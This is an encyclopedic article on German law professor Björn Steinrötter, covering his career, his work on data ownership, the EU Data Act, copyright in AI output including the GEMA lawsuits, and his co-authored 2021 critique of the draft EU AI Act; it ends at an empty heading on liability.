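# Björn Steinrötter: career and work in data law, AI regulation and legal technology

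## Training and career, from Bielefeld to the Potsdam chair

Björn Steinrötter is a German scholar of private law who holds the chair of civil law, IT law and media law at the University of Potsdam. He works on the law of data and digital goods, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, the use of AI to apply the law. He helped found the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association of lawyers and other specialists working on AI and robotics law. His first field was the conflict of laws, the rules that determine which country's law governs a cross-border case and which courts may hear it.

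### From the bank to the chair

Steinrötter completed a bank apprenticeship before studying law at Bielefeld University, he recalls in *Do We Want Artificial Intelligence to Administer Law?*, a University of Potsdam magazine portrait from autumn 2020. As a student he worked at the chair of Professor Staudinger, a civil lawyer. By 2011 the two were publishing together on cross-border online shopping by consumers and on the EU's conflict-of-laws regulations. His course list, *Lehre* (2020), shows that he stood in for Staudinger in a revision course on property law that summer and taught civil law at a college of public administration in Münster until early 2013. He defended his doctoral thesis at Bielefeld in February 2014.

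He did his legal clerkship in Berlin and Sydney. German law graduates need this practical training before they can become judges or attorneys. He had meant to practise law, but the clerkship put him off because he did not much like arguing for people whose position he did not share.

In 2015 he went to the Institute for Legal Informatics at Leibniz University Hannover, where he learned IT law under Professor Christian Heinze. In April 2017 he introduced himself to Hannover's law professors as a candidate for the habilitation, the German qualification for a full professorship, which requires a second major thesis after the doctorate and a lecture before a faculty. His talk was on digital goods in civil law, and he kept its title for the thesis. He was still working towards the habilitation and held a fixed-term post at Heinze's chair when von Lingen (2018) interviewed him for the newsletter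 of GRUR, the German association for intellectual property law.

Steinrötter became junior professor of IT and media law at the University of Potsdam on 1 August 2019, according to the university's *Neu ernannt (2019/2)* (2019). He had not yet finished his habilitation. The post was one of twelve tenure-track positions that the university had advertised the year before, so he could move up to a permanent professorship after a successful evaluation. Germany created junior professorships partly as an alternative to the habilitation, but law faculties still value it, and Steinrötter continued working on his. His thesis was 618 manuscript pages long. In December 2024 he gave his habilitation lecture at Heidelberg, on the right to repair.

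Steinrötter was appointed to the full chair at about the same time, most likely between September 2024 and January 2025. Steinrötter's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2024), a list of publications and talks dated September 2024, still has the junior professorship in its heading and lists the habilitation thesis as under review. The University of Potsdam's *Öffentliche Stellenausschreibung* (2025), a 22 January advertisement for a research post at the professorship of civil law, IT law and media law, names him as the contact. The next version of the list, Steinrötter's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025) of November, names the chair.

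### Which law governs a misleading prospectus

The doctoral thesis, published in 2014, runs to 508 pages and won the dissertation prize of a regional lawyers' society. It mainly covers prospectus liability. A company that offers securities to the public usually has to publish a prospectus describing the business and its risks. If the prospectus is misleading, investors who lost money can claim damages. The company, the exchange and the investors are often in different countries, which have different rules on who is liable and for how much.

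The title states Steinrötter's answer, an "akzessorische Anknüpfung an das Kapitalmarktordnungsstatut". This means that the civil claim has no conflict rule of its own and follows the law that regulates the capital market. The title also extends the model to the private law of company takeovers and restricts the parties' freedom to choose a different law.

Suppose a Canadian mining company offers its shares to the public only in Germany and lists them in Frankfurt. The German regulator approves the prospectus, which conceals that the main mine has flooded. One buyer lives in Vienna and another in Milan, and each paid from an account at home. Under the EU's general rule for such claims, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies. If the damage is the money missing from each buyer's account, Austrian law governs the first claim and Italian law the second, and the company faces a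 different liability regime in each country where it has buyers. Under Steinrötter's rule, German law governs both claims because the prospectus had to satisfy the rules of the German market. The company can work out its exposure in advance, and buyers who relied on the same document get the same treatment. The restriction on choice of law prevents the company from writing the law of a more lenient country into its terms. However, the buyer in Vienna has to rely on German law, which may protect her less well than Austrian law.

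In *Kolassa* (2015) the Court of Justice of the EU allowed an investor from Vienna to sue a British bank at home because the loss had occurred directly in his account there. Steinrötter wrote a note on the judgment and, in the title of an article from the same year, called cross-border prospectus liability a notorious problem case. In 2021 the Court took a narrower view in a case that a Dutch investors' association had brought against the oil company BP in the Netherlands. It held that a Dutch investment account did not give Dutch courts jurisdiction if BP had no statutory reporting duties in that country. Steinrötter commented on this judgment too, with J. Markert. Both judgments concern which court may hear a claim and leave open which law applies. But the BP judgment gives weight to the place whose market rules bind the company, which is close to the connection the thesis had proposed.

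In 2020 Steinrötter published a handbook chapter on jurisdiction and applicable law in crypto token trading, and an English version followed in 2022. As he explained in the university's portrait, lawyers have usually applied the law of the place where the market is located to such trades. But bitcoin holders can trade directly with each other over a worldwide computer network, without an exchange or a financial market in any identifiable place, so that rule has no market to refer to.

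He explained that the next fallback would be the general rule for sales, which applies the law of the seller's country. The rule is legally sound but often hard to apply, because more and more sellers trade under a pseudonym or anonymously. If the buyer in Vienna knows the seller only as a string of characters, neither she nor a judge can tell which country's law applies. The rule from the thesis has a similar gap, because it applies the law of a regulated market to liability claims and so cannot be used where no state regulates the market. The problem is smaller for the many people who buy tokens through an exchange run by a company, since the company has a registered seat and terms of business.

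### IT law and how German lawyers write about it

Most fields of German law, such as contract law and criminal law, group rules by their legal character. Steinrötter describes IT law as starting instead from information technology and collecting the rules that bear on it from every field. One of his examples is a robot that helps look after elderly people. Different parts of the law govern liability for accidents it causes, the use of the data it gathers and the security of its software. He says no one person can cover all of IT law, and he limits himself to civil law, data law, intellectual property and the conflict of laws.

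Steinrötter does not think IT lawyers need to know how to program, but he wants them to have regular contact with people who do. His example is a self-driving car that must hit either an elderly couple or a mother and her child, a dilemma to which lawyers and ethicists have devoted whole conferences. He points out that an engineer would object that the case is very rare, that the sensors may not reliably tell the two groups apart, and that the software works with probabilities and cannot know beforehand whether anyone will die. He therefore thinks the useful question is how a car should distribute risk, and considers the philosophers' dilemma mostly beside the point. His criticism of the example is fair, but someone still has to decide whose risk the car should reduce first.

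His work often deals with three EU regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies may process personal data. The Data Act gives users of connected products, such as cars or farm machines, access to the data these products generate. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk.

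German law professors write much of their work on such statutes for judges and practising lawyers as well as for colleagues. The typical form is the commentary, which goes through a statute provision by provision and explains what each term means, how courts have interpreted it and where scholars disagree. Lawyers often look there first when a clause is unclear, so a commentator can influence how courts read a new law before they have decided any cases on it. Handbooks are organised by topic instead. Monthly journals publish shorter articles and notes on new judgments, and a few "archive journals" publish longer and more theoretical work.

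Steinrötter has written in all these forms, and his list of November 2025 has 159 numbered entries, including editorships. He wrote about 200 pages on contracts for digital products for the 2023 edition of *Staudinger*, a multi-volume commentary on the German Civil Code (named after its founder, Julius von Staudinger, not the professor in Bielefeld). With Christian Czychowski and T. Lettl, he edited an 854-page commentary on the Data Act, which appeared in 2025. He has also annotated large parts of the GDPR, including the provisions on consent and on the rights of people whose data others process. His views on a given question are spread across many places, often in a few paragraphs under a single article of a statute.

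Steinrötter has co-edited *Recht Digital* since its founding in November 2020 and the *Zeitschrift für Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht*, a journal of AI law, since it started in August 2024. In 2025 he joined the editors of *MMR*, a monthly IT law journal.

### The Robotics and AI Law Society

Martin Ebers, then a lecturer at Humboldt University in Berlin, had the idea for RAILS and took it to Steinrötter. A first meeting followed in Berlin in early 2017, and that August eight founders, including Heinze, set up the society in Hannover, according to RAILS's *Who we are*. Seven were lawyers and the other, Sami Haddadin, was a robotics researcher.

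RAILS's *Statute* obliges the society to work neutrally and without profit. Its tasks include bringing lawyers together with engineers, economists and philosophers, holding conferences, and giving opinions on draft laws. The members elect an unpaid executive board for four years, made up of a chairman, two deputies and up to two others. A board of trustees advises on academic projects, and a separate advisory board brings in people from practice, so far mostly large law firms. Steinrötter told von Lingen that the society would stay independent and put scholarship first. He also said its lawyers wanted to be critical without slowing innovation, a position that makes RAILS more likely to propose conditions for a technology than to ask for a halt.

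The first conference, in Hannover on 23 March 2018, covered how AI and robots would change individual fields of law, from liability to labour law. Most speakers thought existing law could deal with the problems then foreseeable, with some targeted changes. Steinrötter agreed, and added that lawyers needed to learn more about the technology. He thought a worldwide legal framework was utopian and wanted European rules wherever possible. RAILS had not yet taken part in any EU legislation because it had too few people. Three years later, he and four other members published a critique of the European Commission's draft AI Act.

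The second conference, held in Berlin in April 2019, dealt with a European approach to governing AI. RAILS had to cancel the third, on IT security, planned for Bochum in April 2020, and held it online in March 2021. Steinrötter also helped to organise the fifth, on AI and robots in medicine, in March 2023. In November 2025, RAILS and the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin digitalisation research centre, held a joint conference on how authorities should supervise and enforce the AI Act. RAILS also holds webinars between conferences. Its *Monats-Archive* (2025) announced one for June 2025 on the AI Act's requirement that companies train their staff in the use of AI.

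Steinrötter has been on the executive board of RAILS since the beginning. He was deputy chairman in 2020. A University of Potsdam interview published online in January 2026, *Navigating the Bureaucratic Jungle with Artificial Intelligence?*, still lists him as a board member, though it deals mainly with his opinion for the Federal Ministry of the Interior. RAILS's *Imprint & provider identification according to § 5 TMG* names him as one of five people who may act for the society, along with Ebers, Jan de Bruyne, Hannah Ruschemeier and Michael Kolain. The society's website also lists him on the board of trustees.

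### Other posts and travel law

At Potsdam he co-directs a research centre on intellectual property, digitalisation and competition, according to the Science Media Center's profile for journalists, *Prof. Dr. Björn Steinrötter*. He chairs the trustees of the German Foundation for Law and Informatics and co-edited the 2024 and 2025 conference volumes of its autumn academy, a yearly meeting of IT lawyers. He also sits on GRUR's expert committee on data law.

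Steinrötter has also worked on travel law for more than a decade. He wrote a commentary of about 300 manuscript pages on the EU regulation on air passenger rights and a slightly longer one on package travel contracts, and he has co-edited the journal *ReiseRecht aktuell* since 2019. This work overlaps with his interest in legal tech, software that carries out or supports legal work. EU law fixes the compensation for a badly delayed flight at a few standard sums, so a computer can check many claims with little more than the flight number and the length of the delay. Companies built businesses on this early, and travel law became one of the first areas where legal tech competed with attorneys. In a 2019 editorial, Steinrötter asked whether legal tech was the beginning of the end for travel lawyers.

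## Data, digital goods and AI output: who may own and use them

### Whether anyone can own data

When Steinrötter moved into IT law in Hannover, German lawyers were arguing about whether anyone can own data. The German Civil Code restricts ownership to physical objects. A car maker therefore owns the server that stores a brake sensor's readings, but property law gives it no right in the readings. Lawyers disagreed about whether another rule already filled this gap and, if not, whether the EU should create a new right.

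They distinguished between data as code and data as meaning. Syntactic information is the string of signs, such as the zeros and ones in the sensor's log file. Semantic information is what the string means, for instance that a brake disc reached 400 degrees at noon. A right in the meaning would let its holder stop others from using a fact, so supporters of data ownership mostly asked for a right in the code alone. The holder could then stop others from copying the log file, but a competitor could measure the same disc with its own sensor and freely use the new file.

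In January 2017 the European Commission put a right of this kind up for discussion. It would have covered non-personal machine data and belonged to the owner or long-term user of the device. The best argument for such a right is that contracts bind only the people who make them. If a garage sells a car's log file to a data broker in breach of contract, the other party to the contract can sue the garage but usually has no contractual claim against the broker. Trade secret law helps only if the file was secret and its holder took steps to protect it. A property right could also be enforced against the broker. It could weaken manufacturers too, who often control data simply because they build devices that nobody else can read.

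One argument against an exclusive right is that sensor data are mostly a by-product, which companies would collect anyway. It is also hard to say who produced the data when one firm built the sensor, another built the car and the driver's braking caused the readings. Data are also non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves them intact for everyone else. GRUR (2017) made this point in its newsletter and noted a growing interest in non-exclusive rights. It treated access to data through competition law as the counterpart to the ownership debate.

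Steinrötter's 2017 paper in the journal *MMR* is titled "Vermeintliche Ausschließlichkeitsrechte an binären Codes" ("Supposed exclusive rights in binary codes"). The title puts him among those who doubted that existing law contained such rights. Thomas Hoeren, an IT lawyer in Münster, had made the strongest case for the opposite view in 2013. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to delete or alter data over which someone else has the right of disposal. Hoeren concluded from this that data must be capable of belonging to someone, and he assigned them to whoever had generated them. Courts could have adopted this view without new legislation. But the sceptics had the better argument about the law as it stood, because the offence applies only if someone else is entitled to the data, and the provision gives no test for identifying that person. That may be enough to punish sabotage, but a buyer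 also needs to know who can sell the data and who inherits them.

In December 2017 Steinrötter gave a talk on data ownership to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministers. Its *Bericht vom 15. Mai 2017* had a chapter on the subject. In 2019 he published his longest treatment of it, a 40-page chapter on the debate over a right in syntactic information. He put "Dateneigentum" (data ownership) in quotation marks in the titles of both the talk and the chapter.

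### A field called data economy law

By then he was also working on rules that let people use data without owning them. One was the GDPR's right to portability, which since 2018 has let people take the data they gave to one online service and move them to another. In a talk in June 2018, Steinrötter asked whether this right was hard law or pure symbolism. In January 2019, in Munich, he presented the free flow of data as a key element of a "nascent" data economic law.

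Steinrötter calls the field "Datenwirtschaftsrecht", the law on access to, trade in and use of data as an economic good. He used the term as the title of a 2020 chapter in a volume honouring the IT lawyer Jürgen Taeger. The same year, Cambridge University Press published his English chapter on the commercialisation of digital data in the EU in *Algorithms and Law*, edited by Martin Ebers and Susana Navas. The chapter's title refers to both the existing legal framework and the one the EU was planning. In 2021 he wrote on the subject matter and building blocks of an EU data economy law and introduced a series on the field in a data protection journal. He first taught a master's course on data economy law in August 2020 and repeated it every year (Steinrötter 2024).

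Data protection law protects the people whom data describe by limiting what others may do with the data. Data economy law is meant to help data reach people who could make use of them. These aims often conflict, and in a talk in June 2021 Steinrötter called the data intermediary, a service that passes data from those who have them to those who want them, a hinge between the two fields. EU law has since required intermediaries to stay neutral, so they may not exploit the data for their own business. Steinrötter also wrote about data altruism, where people donate data for purposes such as medical research.

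Steinrötter described data economy law as a new sub-field within the law of data. In 2020 it had little legislation of its own, but the EU has since passed the Data Act. This makes it much harder to object that the field is only a heading for parts of contract, competition and intellectual property law. The Commission published its draft of the Act on 23 February 2022, the same day that his research centre in Potsdam was holding an online conference on the law of raw data, at which he introduced the emerging field.

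### How the Data Act gives access

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, regulates who may access data but leaves open who owns them. Its access right involves a user, a data holder and often a third party. The user owns the connected product or has a contract to use it, such as a car lease. The data holder is usually the manufacturer.

Before the sale, the seller has to tell the buyer what data the product will generate and how to access them. If the user cannot read the data directly from the product, she can ask the data holder for them. The holder must supply them free of charge, without undue delay and in the same quality available to the holder, where possible continuously and in real time. This duty covers data the holder can readily obtain and the information needed to interpret them, but not conclusions the holder has drawn from the data with its own software.

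The user can also have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent garage. The garage may use the data only for the purposes it has agreed with the user and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. Neither the user nor the garage may use the data to develop a competing car. The manufacturer may charge the garage a reasonable fee on fair terms, but a small firm pays no more than the cost of making the data available. The largest platform companies, which EU law classes as gatekeepers, cannot receive data in this way.

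The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data. This gives the user some of what supporters of data ownership had wanted, though she can enforce it only against the other party to the contract. The regulation also provides that the EU's special right for makers of databases does not apply to data from connected products, so no one can use that right to claim exclusive control over the data.

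Steinrötter assessed the Data Act twice with Moritz Hennemann, another data law scholar, in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a weekly for lawyers in all fields. In 2022 they asked whether the draft was the foundation of the new EU data economy law. In 2024 they reviewed the adopted text under the heading of new instruments, old frictions and structural decisions. In the 2025 commentary he edited with Czychowski and Lettl, Steinrötter wrote the introduction and the sections on product design, the user's access right and how that right relates to other access rights. He explained the rules on terms and fees in a second commentary.

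As adopted, the regulation tightens the design duty for products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026. Where relevant and technically feasible, the user must be able to get the data directly, without asking the manufacturer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in its Digital Omnibus package. These would let manufacturers refuse to hand over trade secrets if they showed a high risk that the secrets would reach countries with weaker protection, and would move several other EU data laws into the Data Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before such changes can take effect.

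### The borrowed car

The hardest cases arise when the data also concern someone other than the user. Suppose a woman lends her connected car to her adult son every Tuesday. She wants an independent garage to find out why the brakes overheat, so she asks the manufacturer to send the garage the car's data for the past three months. The file contains brake temperatures and error codes, but also times and locations, which show that her son drove to an oncology clinic every Tuesday.

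Under the Data Act, the mother is the user and can demand the file. The son has no contract for the car, so he has no rights as a user. But under the GDPR the trips are his personal data, and stricter rules apply because they point to an illness. The manufacturer needs a legal basis to disclose them, and his mother's request is not one. It therefore risks a fine under the GDPR if it sends everything and may breach the Data Act if it sends nothing.

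Under the final text of the Data Act, data protection law prevails in a conflict. A user can receive another person's data only if the GDPR provides a legal basis, which here would most likely be the son's explicit consent. Without it, the manufacturer should separate the file and send the garage the temperatures and error codes without the trips. This works well for brakes but badly for an insurer that wants to know how the car is driven, because the data it needs describe the driver's behaviour. It also leaves the first decision to the manufacturer, which may want a reason to refuse.

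Steinrötter addressed the conflict between the Data Act and the GDPR before the Data Act was final. He had written on data protection in connected vehicles in 2021. In October 2022 he spoke on the relation between the two laws at GRUR's annual meeting, and in 2023 he published an article on it in GRUR's journal. The article's subtitle describes it as a contribution to the doctrine of how EU digital statutes rank when more than one applies to the same facts. Such a doctrine was needed because, under the Commission's draft, data protection law would continue to apply, but there was no express rule on which law took priority. A clause added later settles the ranking, but someone must still decide for each file whose data it contains and whether there is a legal basis for passing the data on.

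### Digital goods and contracts for them

The habilitation thesis examines control over digital goods in general. According to its subtitle, it covers what is special about handling them in civil law, with particular attention to data protection and intellectual property. In November 2025 Steinrötter was preparing to publish it in 2026, along with *Recht der Daten*, a textbook on data protection and data economy law. Neither seems to have come out by December 2026.

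In 2020 Steinrötter wrote with St. Bohlsen about what happens to data when a creditor seizes a debtor's property or the debtor becomes insolvent. A bailiff can take a laptop, but its value may lie in files that the law does not treat as things. Steinrötter also reviewed a book arguing for ownership of bitcoin. In a 2023 talk in Augsburg, he proposed using contract law to strengthen users against others' exclusive control over digital content, whether that control comes from a legal right or only from technology.

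Since 1 January 2022, German contract law has had special rules for digital products such as apps, streaming services and e-books, which implement an EU directive. They give consumers remedies for defective products and oblige suppliers to provide updates. They also apply when the consumer provides personal data instead of paying. If someone using a fitness app on these terms withdraws her consent to the processing of her data, as the GDPR allows, the contract remains valid. The supplier can end it if it cannot reasonably be expected to continue without the data, but it cannot claim damages from her for withdrawing. Steinrötter explains this provision, among others, in the *Staudinger* commentary.

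He has also written on the rental of digital products, partly with L. M. Schauer. When a company subscribes to cloud accounting software, the Civil Code applies the rules on renting physical things by analogy. The provider therefore has to keep the software working throughout the term, and the fee falls if it does not. For consumers, the rules on digital products largely apply instead.

In a 2025 article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, Steinrötter reviewed three years of the reformed contract law. He gave his verdict in the title, "klassisch statt digital" ("classic instead of digital"). The reform had also changed ordinary sales law, so there was plenty of non-digital law to discuss.

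### AI output and the Munich judgment

Generative AI also raises the question of who owns content that may have no human creator. Daria Kim, a legal scholar in Munich, explains in the Max Planck Society's *On ChatGPT and Copyright* that German copyright always requires a certain level of human creativity. Politik & Kultur's *Umgang des Urheberrechts mit kulturschaffender KI* describes a project that fed 346 Rembrandt paintings into an AI system. The system composed a new picture from 170,000 fragments, and a 3D printer made it look like an oil painting by Rembrandt. People selected the paintings and ran the software, but if the software determined what the picture looks like, nobody made the creative choices that copyright requires, and anyone may copy it.

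Steinrötter discussed authorship in a University of Potsdam interview in February 2024. Later that year, he and A.-L. Borchert published an article asking whether generative AI is a tool, a maker of works or a maker of "non-works". The answer depends on how a person uses the AI. An illustrator who draws a figure and has software fill in the background remains the author of the figure. Someone who types "a love poem for Anna" and takes the first result has probably created nothing that copyright protects.

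The article also covers the protection of investment, which does not depend on creativity. German law gives record producers a right in their recordings because of the money and organisation they put in. A company that releases an AI-generated song might therefore try to claim that right even though nobody composed the song. Steinrötter and Borchert wrote about protecting AI output and about protection from it. Authorship is also hard to prove in practice, since one can seldom tell from a finished text who or what wrote it. *Man or machine* (2025) looks for rules of evidence that would spare real authors an impossible burden of proof without presuming human authorship where there was none.

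Songwriters more urgently need protection from AI output. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Conventus Law's *Germany*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models store no texts, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

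On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. According to lecture slides by Förster (2026), the court held that a developer may copy texts to prepare them for training, because copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. But if a model has memorised lyrics so that they can be recovered from it, the model contains a copy of them, which the exception does not cover. The court also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the court granted most of GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

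Steinrötter put the judgment in context on the radio station NDR 2 that afternoon. He had co-written a handbook chapter on the text and data mining exception in 2021.

In September 2024, a Hamburg court had reached a decision more favourable to AI developers, which bidt's *Intellectual property and AI* cites in support of the view that the exception can cover AI training. But that case concerned the copying of a photograph for a training dataset, and the Munich court also accepted the exception at that stage. The main dispute is about what remains in the model afterwards. Förster notes that some legal scholars agree with the Munich court on this point. Peters and Rützel (2025), in *AI and Copyright Law*, report that the Munich court saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, although the exception comes from an EU directive.

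The case then went to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, where Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists it as pending. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that GEMA won again at first instance on 31 July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno, a US company with about two million paying subscribers whose software generates songs on request. This case was about compositions. The music site laut.de, in *KI-Urteil* (2026), names six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and says Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from copying the songs or training on them without permission and ordered it to disclose its profits from them. It also found that Suno owed damages but left the amount open.

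The Suno judgment was not final either, and the OpenAI appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. GEMA wants the copying to end. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that GEMA is also seeking licence fees for training, for the output and for users' later use of that output, such as putting a generated song online.

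## AI regulation: the 2021 critique and the law that followed

### Existing law and care robots

When Steinrötter began working on AI, the EU had no statute on it, and lawyers had to ask how far existing law covered it. In September 2020 he, Ebers, Heinze and T. Krügel published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Robotik*, a legal handbook of more than 1,000 pages. That year he told the University of Potsdam that current laws often only seem unfit for new technology. He said many turn out to be far-sighted and well drafted, and may need only a suitable interpretation or a specific amendment.

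He wrote the handbook's nearly 40-page chapter on personal robots in care and a separate article on their data protection problems. Suppose a robot in a German care home lifts a resident out of bed and drops her. The home owes her safe care under its contract and must pay if its staff set the robot up carelessly. The manufacturer is liable if the robot was defective, and the GDPR limits the use of camera footage from her bedroom. None of these rules was written for robots. They protect her less well if nobody was careless and the robot learned the faulty movement from data, because she would then have to prove a defect that even experts may be unable to find.

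Existing law also fits his view that self-driving cars raise questions of "risk ethics" more than staged dilemmas. In negligence cases, courts already deal with uncertainty by judging which precautions were reasonable given how likely and how serious an accident was.

### The Commission's draft

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law specifically for AI. The draft banned a few uses, imposed detailed duties on high-risk ones, required disclosure for others, such as deepfakes, and set no requirements for the rest. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product or because its use was on a list that included recruitment and credit scoring. Most duties fell on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market. Before doing so, the provider had to ensure that the system passed a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets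 the legal requirements. The draft placed fewer duties on the business or authority using the system, which it called the "user" and the final Act calls the "deployer".

That October, Steinrötter published a critique with four other RAILS members: Ebers, Veronica Hoch, Frank Rosenkranz and Hannah Ruschemeier. *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the risk-based approach and called the draft a step in the right direction, but argued that the proposal covered too many programs and controlled the dangerous ones too loosely. All five worked on the concept and the text, so one cannot credit a passage to Steinrötter alone. A shorter German version appeared in *Recht Digital*.

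### Where the draft went too far

The draft's definition of AI covered almost every computer program. Ebers and colleagues accepted this for the bans, since it makes little difference to citizens whether a machine-learning model or a set of fixed rules manipulates them. They objected to it for high-risk systems, because the duties there address features of machine learning, such as opacity and dependence on data, that simple programs have only in part or not at all.

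This is a good argument against imposing training-data duties on systems that have no training data, but a weaker one for excluding simple programs altogether. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on little more than averaged annual income. Their own point about the bans applies here too, because the formula's simplicity did not help the people affected.

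The draft also required training data to be free of errors. Ebers and colleagues considered this technically impossible and pointed out that some privacy techniques add noise to data to prevent identification of individuals. They wanted providers to take appropriate measures against errors instead. They also criticised the draft for requiring providers to look for "bias" without defining it. A recruitment tool can select men and women at the same rate, or it can treat applicants with the same recorded qualifications alike. It often cannot do both if the recorded qualifications of the two groups differ, and the draft did not specify which mattered more.

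Under the draft, researchers who worked with a company and published a model might have counted as providers and had to meet the same requirements as a business. Ebers and colleagues noted that the GDPR has an exception for research and the draft had none. They also asked who would be responsible when somebody builds a general-use system into a high-risk product and the original developer has little say in it.

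### Where it did too little

For most uses on the high-risk list, providers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Ebers and colleagues thought this gave providers too much discretion. A provider would decide whether its software was AI, whether it was likely to cause harm, and how to meet requirements that the draft stated only in general terms.

The proposal left the details to private European standards bodies. Ebers and colleagues saw the value of technical standards but objected to letting these bodies make political decisions, such as which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit and how much transparency to require. They argued that courts would have little control over the standards and that consumer groups would have little influence on them. They wanted the legislature to settle the political questions in binding law and leave the standards bodies to work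 out specific applications.

They called the lack of individual rights "arguably one of the most crucial points". Under the draft, the provider of a recruitment tool had to make its output understandable to the employer. But nobody had to explain anything to a rejected applicant, who could neither complain to the supervisory authority nor sue for a breach of the regulation. The five asked for a duty to explain AI-based decisions to the people affected.

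The draft banned social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, only when public authorities did it or had it done for them. Ebers and colleagues asked the Commission to look again at private scoring in areas such as credit and housing. The draft also restricted live biometric identification by the police in public places, but Ebers and colleagues expected everyday police work to fall within the exceptions regularly. They wanted a general ban on biometric identification in public places that would also bind companies and cover later identification from recordings. They also wanted to prohibit biometric systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity or sexuality, or that claim to recognise their emotions.

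### Breast implants and data sets

Ebers and colleagues supported their call for independent checks by citing 400,000 defective breast implants that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified. But TÜV Rheinland was an outside assessor, so the kind of control they recommended had failed. The French manufacturer had used cheap industrial silicone and hidden it from the auditors, which is a reason for unannounced visits and tests of the finished product. A better argument for outside assessment is that a provider loses sales if it fails its own system, although an assessor whom the provider chooses and pays has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

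Ebers and colleagues also wanted stronger enforcement but opposed a rule giving supervisory authorities full access to training and test data. They argued that the data may no longer exist, or may never have been in one place, as in federated learning, where a model learns from data that stay on many separate devices. They suggested that authorities test the systems thoroughly instead.

Testing can show that a recruitment tool rates mothers lower than other applicants, but it is less useful for finding out why. An authority that cannot see the data must largely rely on the provider's explanation. The technical objections justify an exception where access is impossible, but not where the data are stored on the provider's server.

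### How the adopted Act compares

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares nine of the demands with the Act, including the amendments of July 2026.

| Demand in 2021 | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI for high-risk duties | Art. 3(1) covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. Recital 12 leaves out programs that only execute rules written by people, but expert systems can still count. | Partly met |
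| Require appropriate measures against data errors, not perfection | Art. 10(3) requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". | Met |
| Address social scoring by private bodies | Art. 5(1)(c) applies to public and private bodies. | Met |
| Ban biometric identification in public places, and sorting people by sensitive traits or emotions | Art. 5(1)(f)–(h) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions, and sorting by certain traits. Police may still use live identification in listed cases. | Partly met |
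| Exempt research | Art. 2(6) exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research. | Met |
| Clarify the duties of general-use providers | Arts. 53–55 set duties for developers of general-purpose models. Art. 25 divides responsibility when someone turns a system into a high-risk one. | Met |
| Explain decisions to affected people | Art. 86 gives a right to an explanation for most listed high-risk uses. | Partly met |
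| Consider independent assessment for more high-risk systems | Under Art. 43, biometric systems are the only listed uses that can require an outside assessor. | Not met |
| Drop authorities' full access to data sets | Art. 74(12) keeps it, limited to what the authority needs for its work. | Partly met |

Many organisations were asking for the same things, so the matches do not mean that the critique changed the law. For example, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, credits BEUC's own campaigning with securing the right to an explanation.

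According to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act may now also complain to the supervisory authority. The Act still gives individuals no right of their own to sue for damages.

### The postponed duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans nine practices. Eight of the bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

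The high-risk duties, the main subject of the 2021 critique, still do not apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management. Ebers and colleagues had objected on democratic grounds to the influence of these bodies. The delay added a practical objection, though lawmakers might have needed just as long to agree on the details themselves.

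The later start also widens a gap described in the critique. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in 2026 that selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

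Enforcement has become more centralised than in the draft, which proposed a European board that could only advise. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

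In 2024, Steinrötter and N. Schaller wrote about the requirements for using care robots under the EU's new product safety rules. Since the amendment, a robot that counts as machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. If the robot is a medical device, the AI Act can still apply directly. The amendment reduces the duplicate testing that Ebers and colleagues had warned about, but it has become harder to classify care robots. Manufacturers must first determine whether theirs count as machinery or medical devices.

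### Liability and private law

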